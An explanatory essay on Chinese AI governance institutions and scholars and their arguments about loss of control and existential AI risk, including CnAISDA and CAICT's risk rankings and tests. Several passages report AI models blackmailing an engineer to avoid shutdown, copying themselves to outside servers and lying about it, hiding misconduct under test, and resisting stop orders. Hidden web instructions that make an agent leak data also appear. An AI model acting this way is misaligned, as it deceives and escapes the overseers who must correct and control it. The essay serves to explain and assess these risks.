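# China's AI governance think tanks and public voices on catastrophic and existential AI risk

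## Who the institutions and people are, and what they mean by AI risk

Public discussion of artificial intelligence in China is mostly about growth, industrial upgrading and adoption. A small group of Chinese scholars and institutions also asks whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, could cause mass harm or escape human control. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) trace this concern to a few Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. It reached a wider audience in 2023, when prominent Chinese researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI and a Chinese delegation attended the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Singer and colleagues still regard it as a minority position in Chinese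 policy.

### Four scholars and two organisations

Xue Lan is a public policy scholar. He is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which does policy research and convenes conferences, and of Schwarzman College, which runs an international master's programme. He also chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). Singer and colleagues call him an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In 2021 an advisory body he chaired issued ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep it always under human control.

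Zeng Yi works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) also lists him as a board member of a national AI governance committee. This seems to be the committee Xue chairs, though its English name varies. Zeng has also served on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council in 2023. A different Yi Zeng publishes on language-model safety in the United States.

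Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search and AI company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). In October 2023 he co-founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements at the dialogues.

Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He leads Tsinghua's AI school and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose undergraduate "Yao Class" has trained the founders of several leading Chinese start-ups. President Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024.

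The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has tested AI products as a third party since 2018 and manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), the main industry group (Elmgren and Guest, 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general.

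Concordia AI, led by Brian Tse, is independent of the state. In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, calls it a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Foreign readers learn much of what they know about the Chinese debate from its "State of AI Safety in China" reports and its English newsletter, and Elmgren and Guest used its publications as a starting point for their survey. These sources call for some care because Concordia is also a participant in the debate. It has collected examples of good safety practice with CAICT and written a risk management framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory.

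| Voice | Tie to the state | Usual kinds of text |
|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan and I-AIIG | Chairs the national expert committee; advises the State Council | Speeches, co-authored papers, policy and forum reports |
| Zeng Yi | Professor in the state academy of sciences; sits on the national governance committee | UN briefings, interviews, signed statements |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Professor at a state university; foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | IDAIS statements, speeches |
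| Andrew Yao | Dean at a state university; public praise from Xi | IDAIS statements, conference speeches, research on safety tests |
| CAICT | Think tank within a ministry | Research reports, test results, industry commitments |
| Concordia AI | Social enterprise that works with state-backed bodies | Annual reports, newsletter, risk monitoring |

### What the risk terms cover

In this debate, "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how severe the harm would be, while "misuse" and "loss of control" (失控) describe how it would come about. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the failure of critical infrastructure. Existential risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI for attacks, for example in hacking or weapons development. Loss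 of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic and existential risks can each arise from misuse or loss of control.

If a criminal group uses a frontier AI model to find flaws in a power grid operator's software and then cuts the power, that is misuse, because people chose the target and gave the orders. Whether the attack is also catastrophic depends on its scale. A region losing power for weeks, with its hospitals and water supply failing, would qualify, but a city losing power for an evening hardly would. Even the larger attack would not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild and still run their own affairs.

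At the IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, Yao and Zhang signed a statement that uses much the same classification. The statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reprints in full, lists the electrical grid, hospitals, water supplies and air traffic control as targets that far more people can now attack. The signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They mention loss of control separately, as one of the broader risks still ahead.

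The distinction between misuse and loss of control is less clear once attackers hand the work to an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself. If the agent spreads to networks that nobody told it to touch, and even the attackers cannot stop it, misuse has become loss of control.

A system that people cannot shut down is a case of loss of control, whatever its makers intended and even if it has done no damage. A stock-keeping program that ignored its stop command for an afternoon would fit this definition without being a catastrophe. Loss of control is catastrophic when the damage is very large, and existential only if people permanently lose control of their future. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", a 2024 article in *Science* that Xue and Yao co-authored, describes the severe version as "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

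The London signatories rightly call open-weight releases irreversible, because anyone can download and run the models and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer loses control of distribution, which mainly raises the risk of misuse. This is not loss of control in the sense above, because whoever runs a copy can still switch it off.

People classify the risks differently. At a closed meeting in Shanghai in July 2026, Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). "Cognitive erosion" presumably means that people's thinking weakens as they rely on AI, which can happen without anyone misusing AI or losing control of it.

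### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) means both safety and security. It can refer to a system that misbehaves, an attack on a system, or a threat to the state, and it forms part of the terms for national security and cybersecurity, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains. The intended meaning is clear at an international AI safety summit, but often unclear in a Chinese report on "AI 安全". The translator Jeffrey Ding keeps both meanings in his English title for CAICT's 2025 study, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

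Chinese safety tests can measure political reliability as well as dangerous capabilities. Elmgren and Guest found that the "safety and values" category in FlagEval, the evaluation platform of the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), checks whether a model produces content that is "harmful to the national image" or slanders the Communist Party. The same category covers help with cyberattacks and crimes, which British or American testers would recognise as safety. CAICT's platform, Fangsheng, tests for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality", but also for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. Elmgren and Guest cautiously suggest that these last two items may reflect concern about loss of control. A high "safety" score on either platform could therefore mean mainly that a model is polite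 and politically reliable.

According to Ng, binding rules had also concentrated so far on social stability and data security, although regulators could later use tools such as the compulsory self-assessment to address frontier risks. Official warnings in March 2026 about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, concerned ordinary security risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the national cybersecurity emergency team warned of malicious plugins and of hidden web instructions that make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", with 安全 in its title, to warn about the spread of misinformation, among other risks.

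"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. Elmgren and Guest cite the analyst Matt Sheehan, who argues that when the Communist Party calls for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it has historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. An official call for controllable AI may therefore mean that China should not depend on foreign suppliers, rather than that people should be able to stop an AI system.

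### CnAISDA

Several of these voices take part in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first of those institutes, government bodies that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, at Bletchley in November 2023. Other governments followed, and an international network formed. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions of its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, but China was not a member.

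By then Chinese institutions were competing for the role. In June 2024 Chinese panellists at BAAI's annual conference welcomed the idea of a national institute, and Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In July the party leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision, without specifying which risks. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. In September Zeng spoke at the United Nations and showed a slide naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name.

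Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) argue in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that a coalition let the government avoid choosing among the claimants. The founding members are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another body under the industry ministry. Neither Concordia AI nor Zeng's Beijing-AISI is a founding member, though his institute at the academy is.

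The association launched in February 2025, as Singer and colleagues report. DigiChina described its website on 6 February and expected its inaugural event on the 11th, during the Paris AI Action Summit. I-AIIG, which co-hosted that event, also dates the official launch to February. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, instead gives June 2025. This is probably a mix-up with the publication date of Singer and colleagues' study, which came out that June and which the memo cites in the same passage.

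It is harder to tell who runs the association. DigiChina found no director in February 2025, only ten "experts" whose roles the association's website did not explain. Elmgren and colleagues count Yao, Xue, Zeng and Wei Kai of CAICT among its leaders, along with Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has been its main public spokesperson. Yet Singer and colleagues did not find Fu's name on the website. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

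Fu has written that the association was "established with government support", and Elmgren and colleagues report that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, confirmed this in public. Huo Fupeng, the head of one of the commission's centres, also spoke at the association's Shanghai plenary in July 2025 (Wang 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). The association therefore has government backing, but nobody outside has established which department it answers to, if any, or what the government has authorised it to do. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. I-AIIG now describes it as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes, but I-AIIG is a founding member. The association is not a regulator, and Elmgren and Guest expect that any decision in China to block a model on safety grounds would come from the Cyberspace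 Administration, which is not a member.

The association's English and Chinese texts also differ in emphasis. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese. Singer and colleagues reprint the association's founding initiative in both languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese calls only for early warning, without mentioning thresholds.

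### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence of what these people and organisations think comes in several forms, and a signature on a joint statement is the weakest. It shows that someone publicly endorsed a text, often one that others drafted. Zeng signed the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, which placed extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is one sentence long, so his signature shows that he takes the risk seriously, but not how likely he thinks it is or how he thinks it would happen. An IDAIS signature is stronger evidence because the participants work out a detailed text together over several days. Even then, the wording can differ between languages. The English version of the London statement puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions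 of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

Speakers choose their own emphasis in a speech, so Yao's warning to a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would be eliminated if it did nothing is better evidence of his personal view than any joint statement. He also gave it in China rather than abroad. But speakers also adapt to the occasion. Xue's 2026 talk at a Tsinghua conference on the digital economy dwelt on how roads, insurance and driving licences turned the car into a social system. It included a line about people keeping ultimate control but did not mention catastrophe. He checked the English translation himself, so there is little doubt about the wording. That same spring he joined US Senator Bernie Sanders for a discussion of AI's existential threat, so he had not dropped the subject.

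Signed papers give reasons that a reader can check, unlike a signature alone or most speeches. But the *Science* article has many authors, and outsiders can't tell which sentences Xue or Yao wrote and which they merely accepted. A 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good is better evidence of Xue's own views, because he was its lead drafter.

An institutional report shows what an organisation was willing to publish under its own name. A CAICT report shows what a ministry's think tank considers acceptable to say and how it ranks its priorities, but it does not commit the ministry to anything and may not match what individual researchers believe. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low governance priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, although there is much greater alarm among its partners in CnAISDA. Official texts also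 change between versions. In February 2024 a national standards committee advised AI providers to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication. The committee dropped that passage three months later when it turned the guidance into a draft national standard.

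## The argument that AI could escape human control or end humanity

None of the four scholars has set out the whole argument alone. Yao, Zhang and Xue came closest in a 2024 *Science* article they wrote with Bengio, Hinton and others. They warned that companies were turning to general-purpose systems that act and pursue goals on their own.

Combined with what the four have said elsewhere, the argument is that AI far more capable than today's is coming and nobody can guarantee that it will be safe. An AI far more capable than people would have no reason of its own to protect them. If AI also starts to improve itself without engineers, nobody will know how capable it has become. Yao has mostly argued that nobody can guarantee safety, Zeng that a superintelligence would not care about people, and Xue that AI must not be left to improve itself unsupervised. Zhang has said the most about when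 these developments could happen.

### How soon

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than expected but gave no year (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*).

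In a December 2025 lecture, which Concordia AI summarised, Zhang put truly autonomous and adaptable AGI 15 to 20 years away, so between 2040 and 2045. Some forecasters now expect something similar much earlier. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Much of this gap comes from what Zhang counts as AGI. In a conversation with the economist Zhu Min in autumn 2025, he divided it into stages and predicted "information intelligence" in about four years, "physical intelligence" within ten, and "biological intelligence", which includes brain-computer interfaces, in 15 to 20 (Tsinghua PBCSF's *Min Zhu and Zhang Ya-Qin Discuss the “AI+” Era* (2025)). The forecasters' idea of AGI is closest to information intelligence, which Zhang expects around 2029. That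 earlier date matters more for the question of control, because a system does not need a body or a link to anyone's brain to deceive its developers or rewrite its own code.

Zhang's long timeline for AGI has hardly changed. In an undated text on trends after ChatGPT, published by Tsinghua AIR, he already put real AGI ten or even twenty years away. Either he has not updated the estimate or he now expects more of a system before calling it AGI. His other figures suggest faster progress. In a 2025 editorial for the journal *Science & Technology Review*, he wrote that the length of task AI can handle was doubling every seven months. By November 2026, the evaluator METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on its own tasks, which are mostly software.

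He is also the most optimistic of the four. He hopes for a two-day working week with no loss of pay in about ten years, and predicts more robots than people by around 2035, according to the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. He told Zhu that people ultimately define AI's algorithms and rules, and that past industrial revolutions caused short-term trouble but always did more good in the long run.

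Yet Zhang signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk in May 2023. TechNode counted three Chinese signatories: Zhang, Zeng and Xianyuan Zhan, also of Tsinghua. Yao was not among them, but in October 2025 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence, DIGITIMES reported. Expecting large benefits from AI is consistent with fearing a small chance of extinction. Zhang's remark about rules is harder to reconcile with his editorial, in which he warned that models increasingly deceive, escape constraints and resist human oversight, especially when new versions appear, because people have not fully defined the rules of models that behave this way.

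In an interview published in January 2026, a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, said to Zeng that earlier technologies had brought trouble, but governance then caught up and people benefited, and asked why superintelligence would be different. Zeng replied that earlier technologies were tools, whereas a superintelligence might think independently and better than people do. He also expects it to become conscious, which is a much more doubtful claim, but his argument does not depend on it. Past industrial revolutions cannot settle the matter either way, because none produced anything that could outthink the people governing it.

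### Why nobody can guarantee safety

Yao, who works on the theory of computation, told Jin that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. The designer of a sorting program can specify exactly what it must do and prove that it will do so for every possible list. Nobody can do this for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training. There is also no exact definition of "safe" to base a proof on. Developers test the model instead, but their tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

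Regulators rely on trials rather than such proofs when they approve new drugs, and engineers could object that most useful things come without them. But trials may be less reliable for AI, because an AI system, unlike a drug, might behave differently when it is being tested. That possibility makes Yao's other warning important: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Senator Sanders has since quoted the line. MIRI traces it and Yao's phrase "existential risks" to a report by Vanessa Cai in the *South China Morning Post* of 24 June 2025.

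A Chinese report from the same day seems to show what Yao had in mind. A forum user, YesBox, posted a translated passage in which Yao describes a model that read a manager's internal emails and threatened the manager to avoid a shutdown. This is a second-hand source, but the story closely matches a test that the American company Anthropic ran on its own model, Claude 4. Thomas Urbain reported in *Fortune China* in July 2025 that Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer over an affair when faced with shutdown, and that OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and denied it when caught.

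Urbain added that, at that time, models had deceived people in this way only when researchers deliberately put them in extreme situations. A test in which a model finds compromising emails just before its shutdown is weak evidence of how often models deceive ordinary users. In his *People's Daily* interview, Zeng cited research that partly answers this point. Models in that research hid their misconduct once they recognised a test, so good behaviour under test is no longer very reassuring. But the same finding weakens the blackmail evidence, since a model that recognises a staged scenario may only be acting it out. The experiments show that models can deceive people to stay in operation, but not that all sufficiently intelligent models will, as Yao predicts.

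Zeng went further on proofs at the discussion with Sanders on Capitol Hill in April 2026. He suggested that results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing may make a provably 100% safe AI impossible, according to the transcript in FindTube's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. This seems too strong. Those results rule out a general method that settles such questions for every possible program, but they leave open whether someone can build a particular system so that its safety can be proved. The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song called for building systems this way at a Shanghai forum in 2024, as Concordia AI (2024) reported.

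Zeng's doubts about current training methods are better founded. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. He told *People's Daily* that this would very probably fail for a superintelligence. He did not explain why, but an obvious reason is that the method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. When they no longer can, training rewards answers that look good to them, even if the answers are bad.

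### Why a superintelligence might harm people

In July 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that nobody had given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades. His institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published the briefing in full (International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security*).

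A superintelligence with no reason to protect people would not necessarily have a reason to harm them. Zeng has often compared the relationship to that between people and ants. MIRI's memo quotes the comparison from a March 2024 interview, but he had already used it in an essay for the newspaper *Global Times* on 4 June 2023, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance reprinted. Ants generally survive human indifference, and those that don't are mostly ones whose nests are on building sites. The main question is therefore whether a superintelligence would want something that people need. In the essay, Zeng said only that "many believe" it would compete with people for resources.

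Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, said in a speech in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals that people give them (Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). A system cannot achieve its goal once it is switched off, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computing power, money and electricity. A harmless goal can therefore give a system a motive to resist shutdown and take resources, even if the system does not hate people.

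Zeng gave students at Peking University a similar example in November 2025. He said an AI told to complete a huge calculation, whatever the consequences, might eliminate people to keep all the computing resources for itself (Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025)). He also said he knew of a real military case in which an AI system tried to attack the officer who was stopping it. He named no army, system or date, so the story is weak evidence.

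A language model may learn from human writing that "at any cost" does not include killing everyone, but that does not by itself give it the goal of doing what people mean. Zeng also told *People's Daily* that the internet is full of bad human behaviour and that a superintelligence will inevitably learn from it. This helps to explain why he suggested in his Security Council briefing that people may need to change how they treat each other and other species. He asked the Peking University students whether anyone who fears superintelligence had ever thought of protecting ants.

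Zeng argues, more conventionally, that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic once the system's capabilities amplify it. But that would happen only if nobody could correct the mismatch in time. People live with badly designed laws and companies because they can usually amend the laws or close the companies. The case for catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the claim that a capable AI would resist correction, and the evidence for that comes mostly from staged tests.

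Another doubt is whether AI systems of the present kind could take over. *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* (Baum, 2025) judged that the models of the time were not capable enough. It saw some risk from future models, because experts disagree about the limits of deep learning and existing models had already shown surprising abilities. It recommended watching for warning signs and taking tougher measures only once they appear. The assessment predates the models of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what they can do. Waiting for warning signs also works only if the signs are visible, which is less certain if models can recognise when they are being tested.

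### Dangers that need no superintelligence

In his June 2023 essay, Zeng argued that AI's short-term danger to human survival is more pressing than its long-term one. He wrote that today's AI processes information without understanding it, so it makes mistakes that people cannot predict. If one of its operations threatens human survival, the system will not realise this, because it does not know what a human is or what death means. People may not notice in time, and networks can spread the damage around the world. He also thought that AI could exploit human weaknesses, for instance by inflaming hostility and prejudice between groups, and he feared autonomous weapons.

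Zeng's account explains how a serious accident could happen. It is less convincing about extinction, because he does not show how a mistake, or even a war that AI helped to start, would kill everyone. Nuclear weapons are the most plausible way that could happen, and in the Security Council briefing he asked that humans always make the final decision on their use.

Zeng's view that current AI understands nothing also raises a possible objection to the rest of the argument. If there is "no I" in these systems, as he told the Security Council, it is odd to say, as he did in 2026, that they deceive people to protect themselves. He can reasonably answer that the behaviour is dangerous whatever causes it, just as a chess program can win without knowing what winning means. The objection is a bigger problem for a forecast that AI will stay limited because it lacks understanding. Whether or not public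 models understand anything, METR found in November 2026 that they could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

Zeng wrote the essay partly to defend the extinction statement and a March 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for at least six months. MIRI lists him as a signatory of both. He insisted that neither aimed to impede AI's development, though that is a charitable description of the letter, since it called for a pause.

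Zhang's warnings are also mostly about systems that exist or soon will. At the Shanghai forum in 2024, he listed loss of control, misuse, problems with embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and existential risk from AGI. In the December 2025 lecture, he said the risk of people misusing AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons had risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. He also warned that as agents spread, they could set off unpredictable chains of failures.

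He had made the same points in his editorial, but he gave no scale or test for the CBRN rating there, so it is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. Others share the concern. Yao warned that same December that language models could help someone synthesise harmful DNA, and he proposed a screening system that would protect legitimate users' privacy (Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Scientists Discuss Future of Science and AI*).

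Cascading failures can happen without a criminal or a rebellious AI. Suppose one company's AI purchasing agent misreads a price and cancels its orders. The suppliers' agents detect a collapse in demand and cut production, and other buyers' agents respond to the shortage by hoarding. Each agent does what its owner wanted, but their reactions to one another cause the damage, so such failures are hard to find by testing one model at a time.

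### Self-improvement, and Xue's case for institutions

In an interview that *People's Daily* published at the end of July 2026 and Pekingnology (2026) translated, Xue sorted AI risks into misuse, loss of control and systemic risk (AI's effects on different parts of society). He called loss of control "the most concerning". He said AI might enter a cycle of continuous self-improvement that no longer involves human engineers, and then nobody could know how capable it would become. He called this "a stage that must be avoided".

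Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, gave a similar warning in Shanghai that July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Engineers now decide what to change in a model, check the results and choose whether to continue, and they may notice a problem at each step. An AI that did all this work itself would remove those checks, and a fault in one version's goals could pass unnoticed into the next.

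Self-improvement may run into limits. New models need chips, electricity and time for experiments, and Zhang wrote in his editorial that the returns from pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, were flattening. These limits are a good reason to doubt that capability would explode overnight. But Xue's concern is that people would not know where the process was heading, and that applies to a slow process too. The stage he wants to avoid may also be close. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

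Xue also told *People's Daily* that both misuse and loss of control had "already begun to emerge", but he gave no example. CAICT considers loss of control unlikely in the near term, though it and Xue may mean different things by the term. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of 失控 (loss of control) for AI in Chinese writing. In general use, the word can mean that a thing stops working as people intend or that people can no longer manage it. The milder kind has certainly happened. At the Capitol Hill meeting, the researcher David Krueger described an agent that kept deleting a user's emails after repeated orders to stop.

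In his speech about the car as a social system, which appeared that same month, Xue argued against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In Pekingnology's translation, he questioned the claim that AGI will arrive within two or three years and make trillions of dollars of growth inevitable. He disputed the date less than the assumption that social value follows automatically from better models. Outside a few sectors, he said, AI had made little tangible progress. Years ago there were reports that AI read medical scans more accurately than doctors, but someone still has to take responsibility when a patient's life is at stake. Californian officials told him that self-driving lorries were technically ready for long-haul routes, but they did not expect quick adoption because the drivers' unions were strongly opposed.

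Xue's fear of losing control of AI is compatible with his view that institutions decide what a technology does. When he says that people must avoid unattended self-improvement, he assumes that they can, which a determinist would not. He worries about the point at which people drop out of the process, because institutions then have much less to act on. Authorities did not face this problem with cars, which could not redesign themselves while speed limits were under debate.

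His examples are less reassuring about frontier AI than about ordinary products. Hospitals and drivers' unions can slow an AI system that needs patients or roads, but they cannot stop a company from using AI to improve AI inside its own data centre. Slow adoption in the wider economy is therefore weak evidence that the most dangerous capabilities will arrive slowly.

Timing is a harder problem for him. In the speech he said the car's social system was built between roughly 1910 and 1945. In the interview he said that society once had decades or even a century to absorb a new technology, but that one can now arrive "like a tsunami", and that past experience will not solve the new problems. If he is right, the history of the car shows that institutions matter but gives no reason to expect them to be ready in time.

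## How CAICT and Concordia AI rank and measure the risks

Xue calls loss of control the most concerning AI risk, but CAICT ranks data leaks from chatbots above it. CAICT published this ranking in an AI safety report on 24 November 2025, along with a method for deciding which risks to deal with first. Concordia AI instead scores how dangerous individual models are. In its first results, the loss-of-control score had risen fastest.

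### CAICT's order of priorities

CAICT judges each risk by how severe and likely the harm is and how mature the underlying technology is, according to Concordia AI's summary. Its top priorities are risks that are serious, likely and already visible in current systems, though it gave no examples. Low priorities could include risks from applications still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Its two worked examples fall in between. CAICT gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, because the harm is relatively small but leaks are likely and the technology is mature. It gives medium-low priority to AGI becoming self-aware and escaping control, because the harm would be very severe but CAICT thinks this is unlikely in the near term and the technology is immature.

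Whether this order is reasonable depends heavily on the scale. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Way of scoring | Chatbot data leak | AGI loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Severity × likelihood, each scored from 1 to 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Units of harm × probability in a year | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 |

On the five-point scale, the leak ranks first, as it does in CAICT's ranking. But the scale stops at five, so a catastrophe can count for only two and a half times as much as the leak. If the assessor instead estimates the harm itself and multiplies it by the probability, loss of control ranks first, and would stay there unless its probability fell below about 1 in 110,000 a year.

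Considering technological maturity lowers loss of control further in CAICT's ranking. CAICT may be counting the same fact twice, because the fact that AGI doesn't exist yet is already a reason to think it unlikely to cause harm soon. A more charitable reading is that maturity indicates how much regulators can usefully do now, since they can inspect how a chatbot handles customer data but not a system that nobody has built.

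Multiplying also has a weakness, because nobody knows whether the yearly chance of losing control of AGI is one in a thousand or one in a million. At one in a million, the leak in the example above would again rank first. A ministry could reasonably refuse to set its priorities by such a guess, but "low likelihood" is also a guess and may soon be out of date. CAICT says these risks still call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation as capabilities advance.

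CAICT's evidence on frontier risks was thin. It divided them into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and its evidence for self-awareness was that AI agents had talked to each other in a non-human language. Computers often exchange data in formats that people can't read, so this is weak evidence of self-awareness. It is a better reason to worry about oversight, since people cannot easily supervise agents whose messages they don't understand.

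The report also does not mention CBRN weapons. Concordia AI found this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the danger. According to Concordia AI, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank, presumably Yu, warned of CBRN misuse at CnAISDA's July 2025 plenary in Shanghai. By CAICT's own criteria, such misuse should probably rank above loss of control, because the harm could be enormous and models with relevant knowledge already exist. The subject was not off limits, since a central government white paper on arms control, published three days after the report, described the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent".

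### What CAICT has tested

CAICT has done much more work on cyberattacks. It tested 15 open-source models that write code, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when faced with more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards.

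These figures are worrying, although an attacker with working attack code still needs a vulnerable target. Comparing the models' output with what the same people could find through a search engine would show how much the models add.

CAICT anonymises most of its results, as Jeffrey Ding points out in his newsletter ChinAI. Eleven models had a medium or high rating, and only six of the models tested came from DeepSeek and Zhipu, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must be among the eleven. This is little help to a company deciding which model to avoid. CAICT also reported that harmful output from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attack, but without the starting rate, this could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Companies may be willing to take part only if the results are anonymous, and Ding credits CAICT's work with the industry alliance for the regularity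 of its tests.

The coding tests belong to the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT launched in April 2024. During 2025, its published results covered only coding and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact). All 15 models in one hallucination test had error rates above 10%, according to ChinAI. CAICT had called for long-term monitoring of loss of control but was not yet publishing measurements of it.

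Version 2.0 of the benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, was meant to widen the tests. Concordia AI lists three additions. The first covers frontier safety, including self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The second covers settings such as energy, finance and transport, and the third covers agents and the platforms they run on.

So far CAICT seems to have planned the frontier tests but run few of them. Its results for the first quarter of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The tests that Ding highlighted in the announcement covered coding models, smartphones and development platforms, among other things.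 One would assess an "AI coding autonomy rate", which could be relevant to self-improvement if it measures how much programming a model does without help. Concordia AI said in the spring that it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks, and CAICT does not appear to have published any results on deception or loss of control since then.

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under the same ministry, began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The institute said that current frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. Its benchmark will assess models on six dimensions, including content safety, fairness, privacy and "value alignment", and will also cover 31 specific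 risks. None of the six dimensions is about loss of control or weapons, though some of the 31 risks may be. The benchmark seems to fit a pattern CAICT had observed, in which Chinese tests check more for compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

### Warning lines and a risk index

The risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses test results to determine how a developer should respond. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that developers must not accept. If a model is below the yellow line, the developer can deploy it routinely while continuing to monitor it. If it is between the lines, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment. If it is beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development,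 deployment or both.

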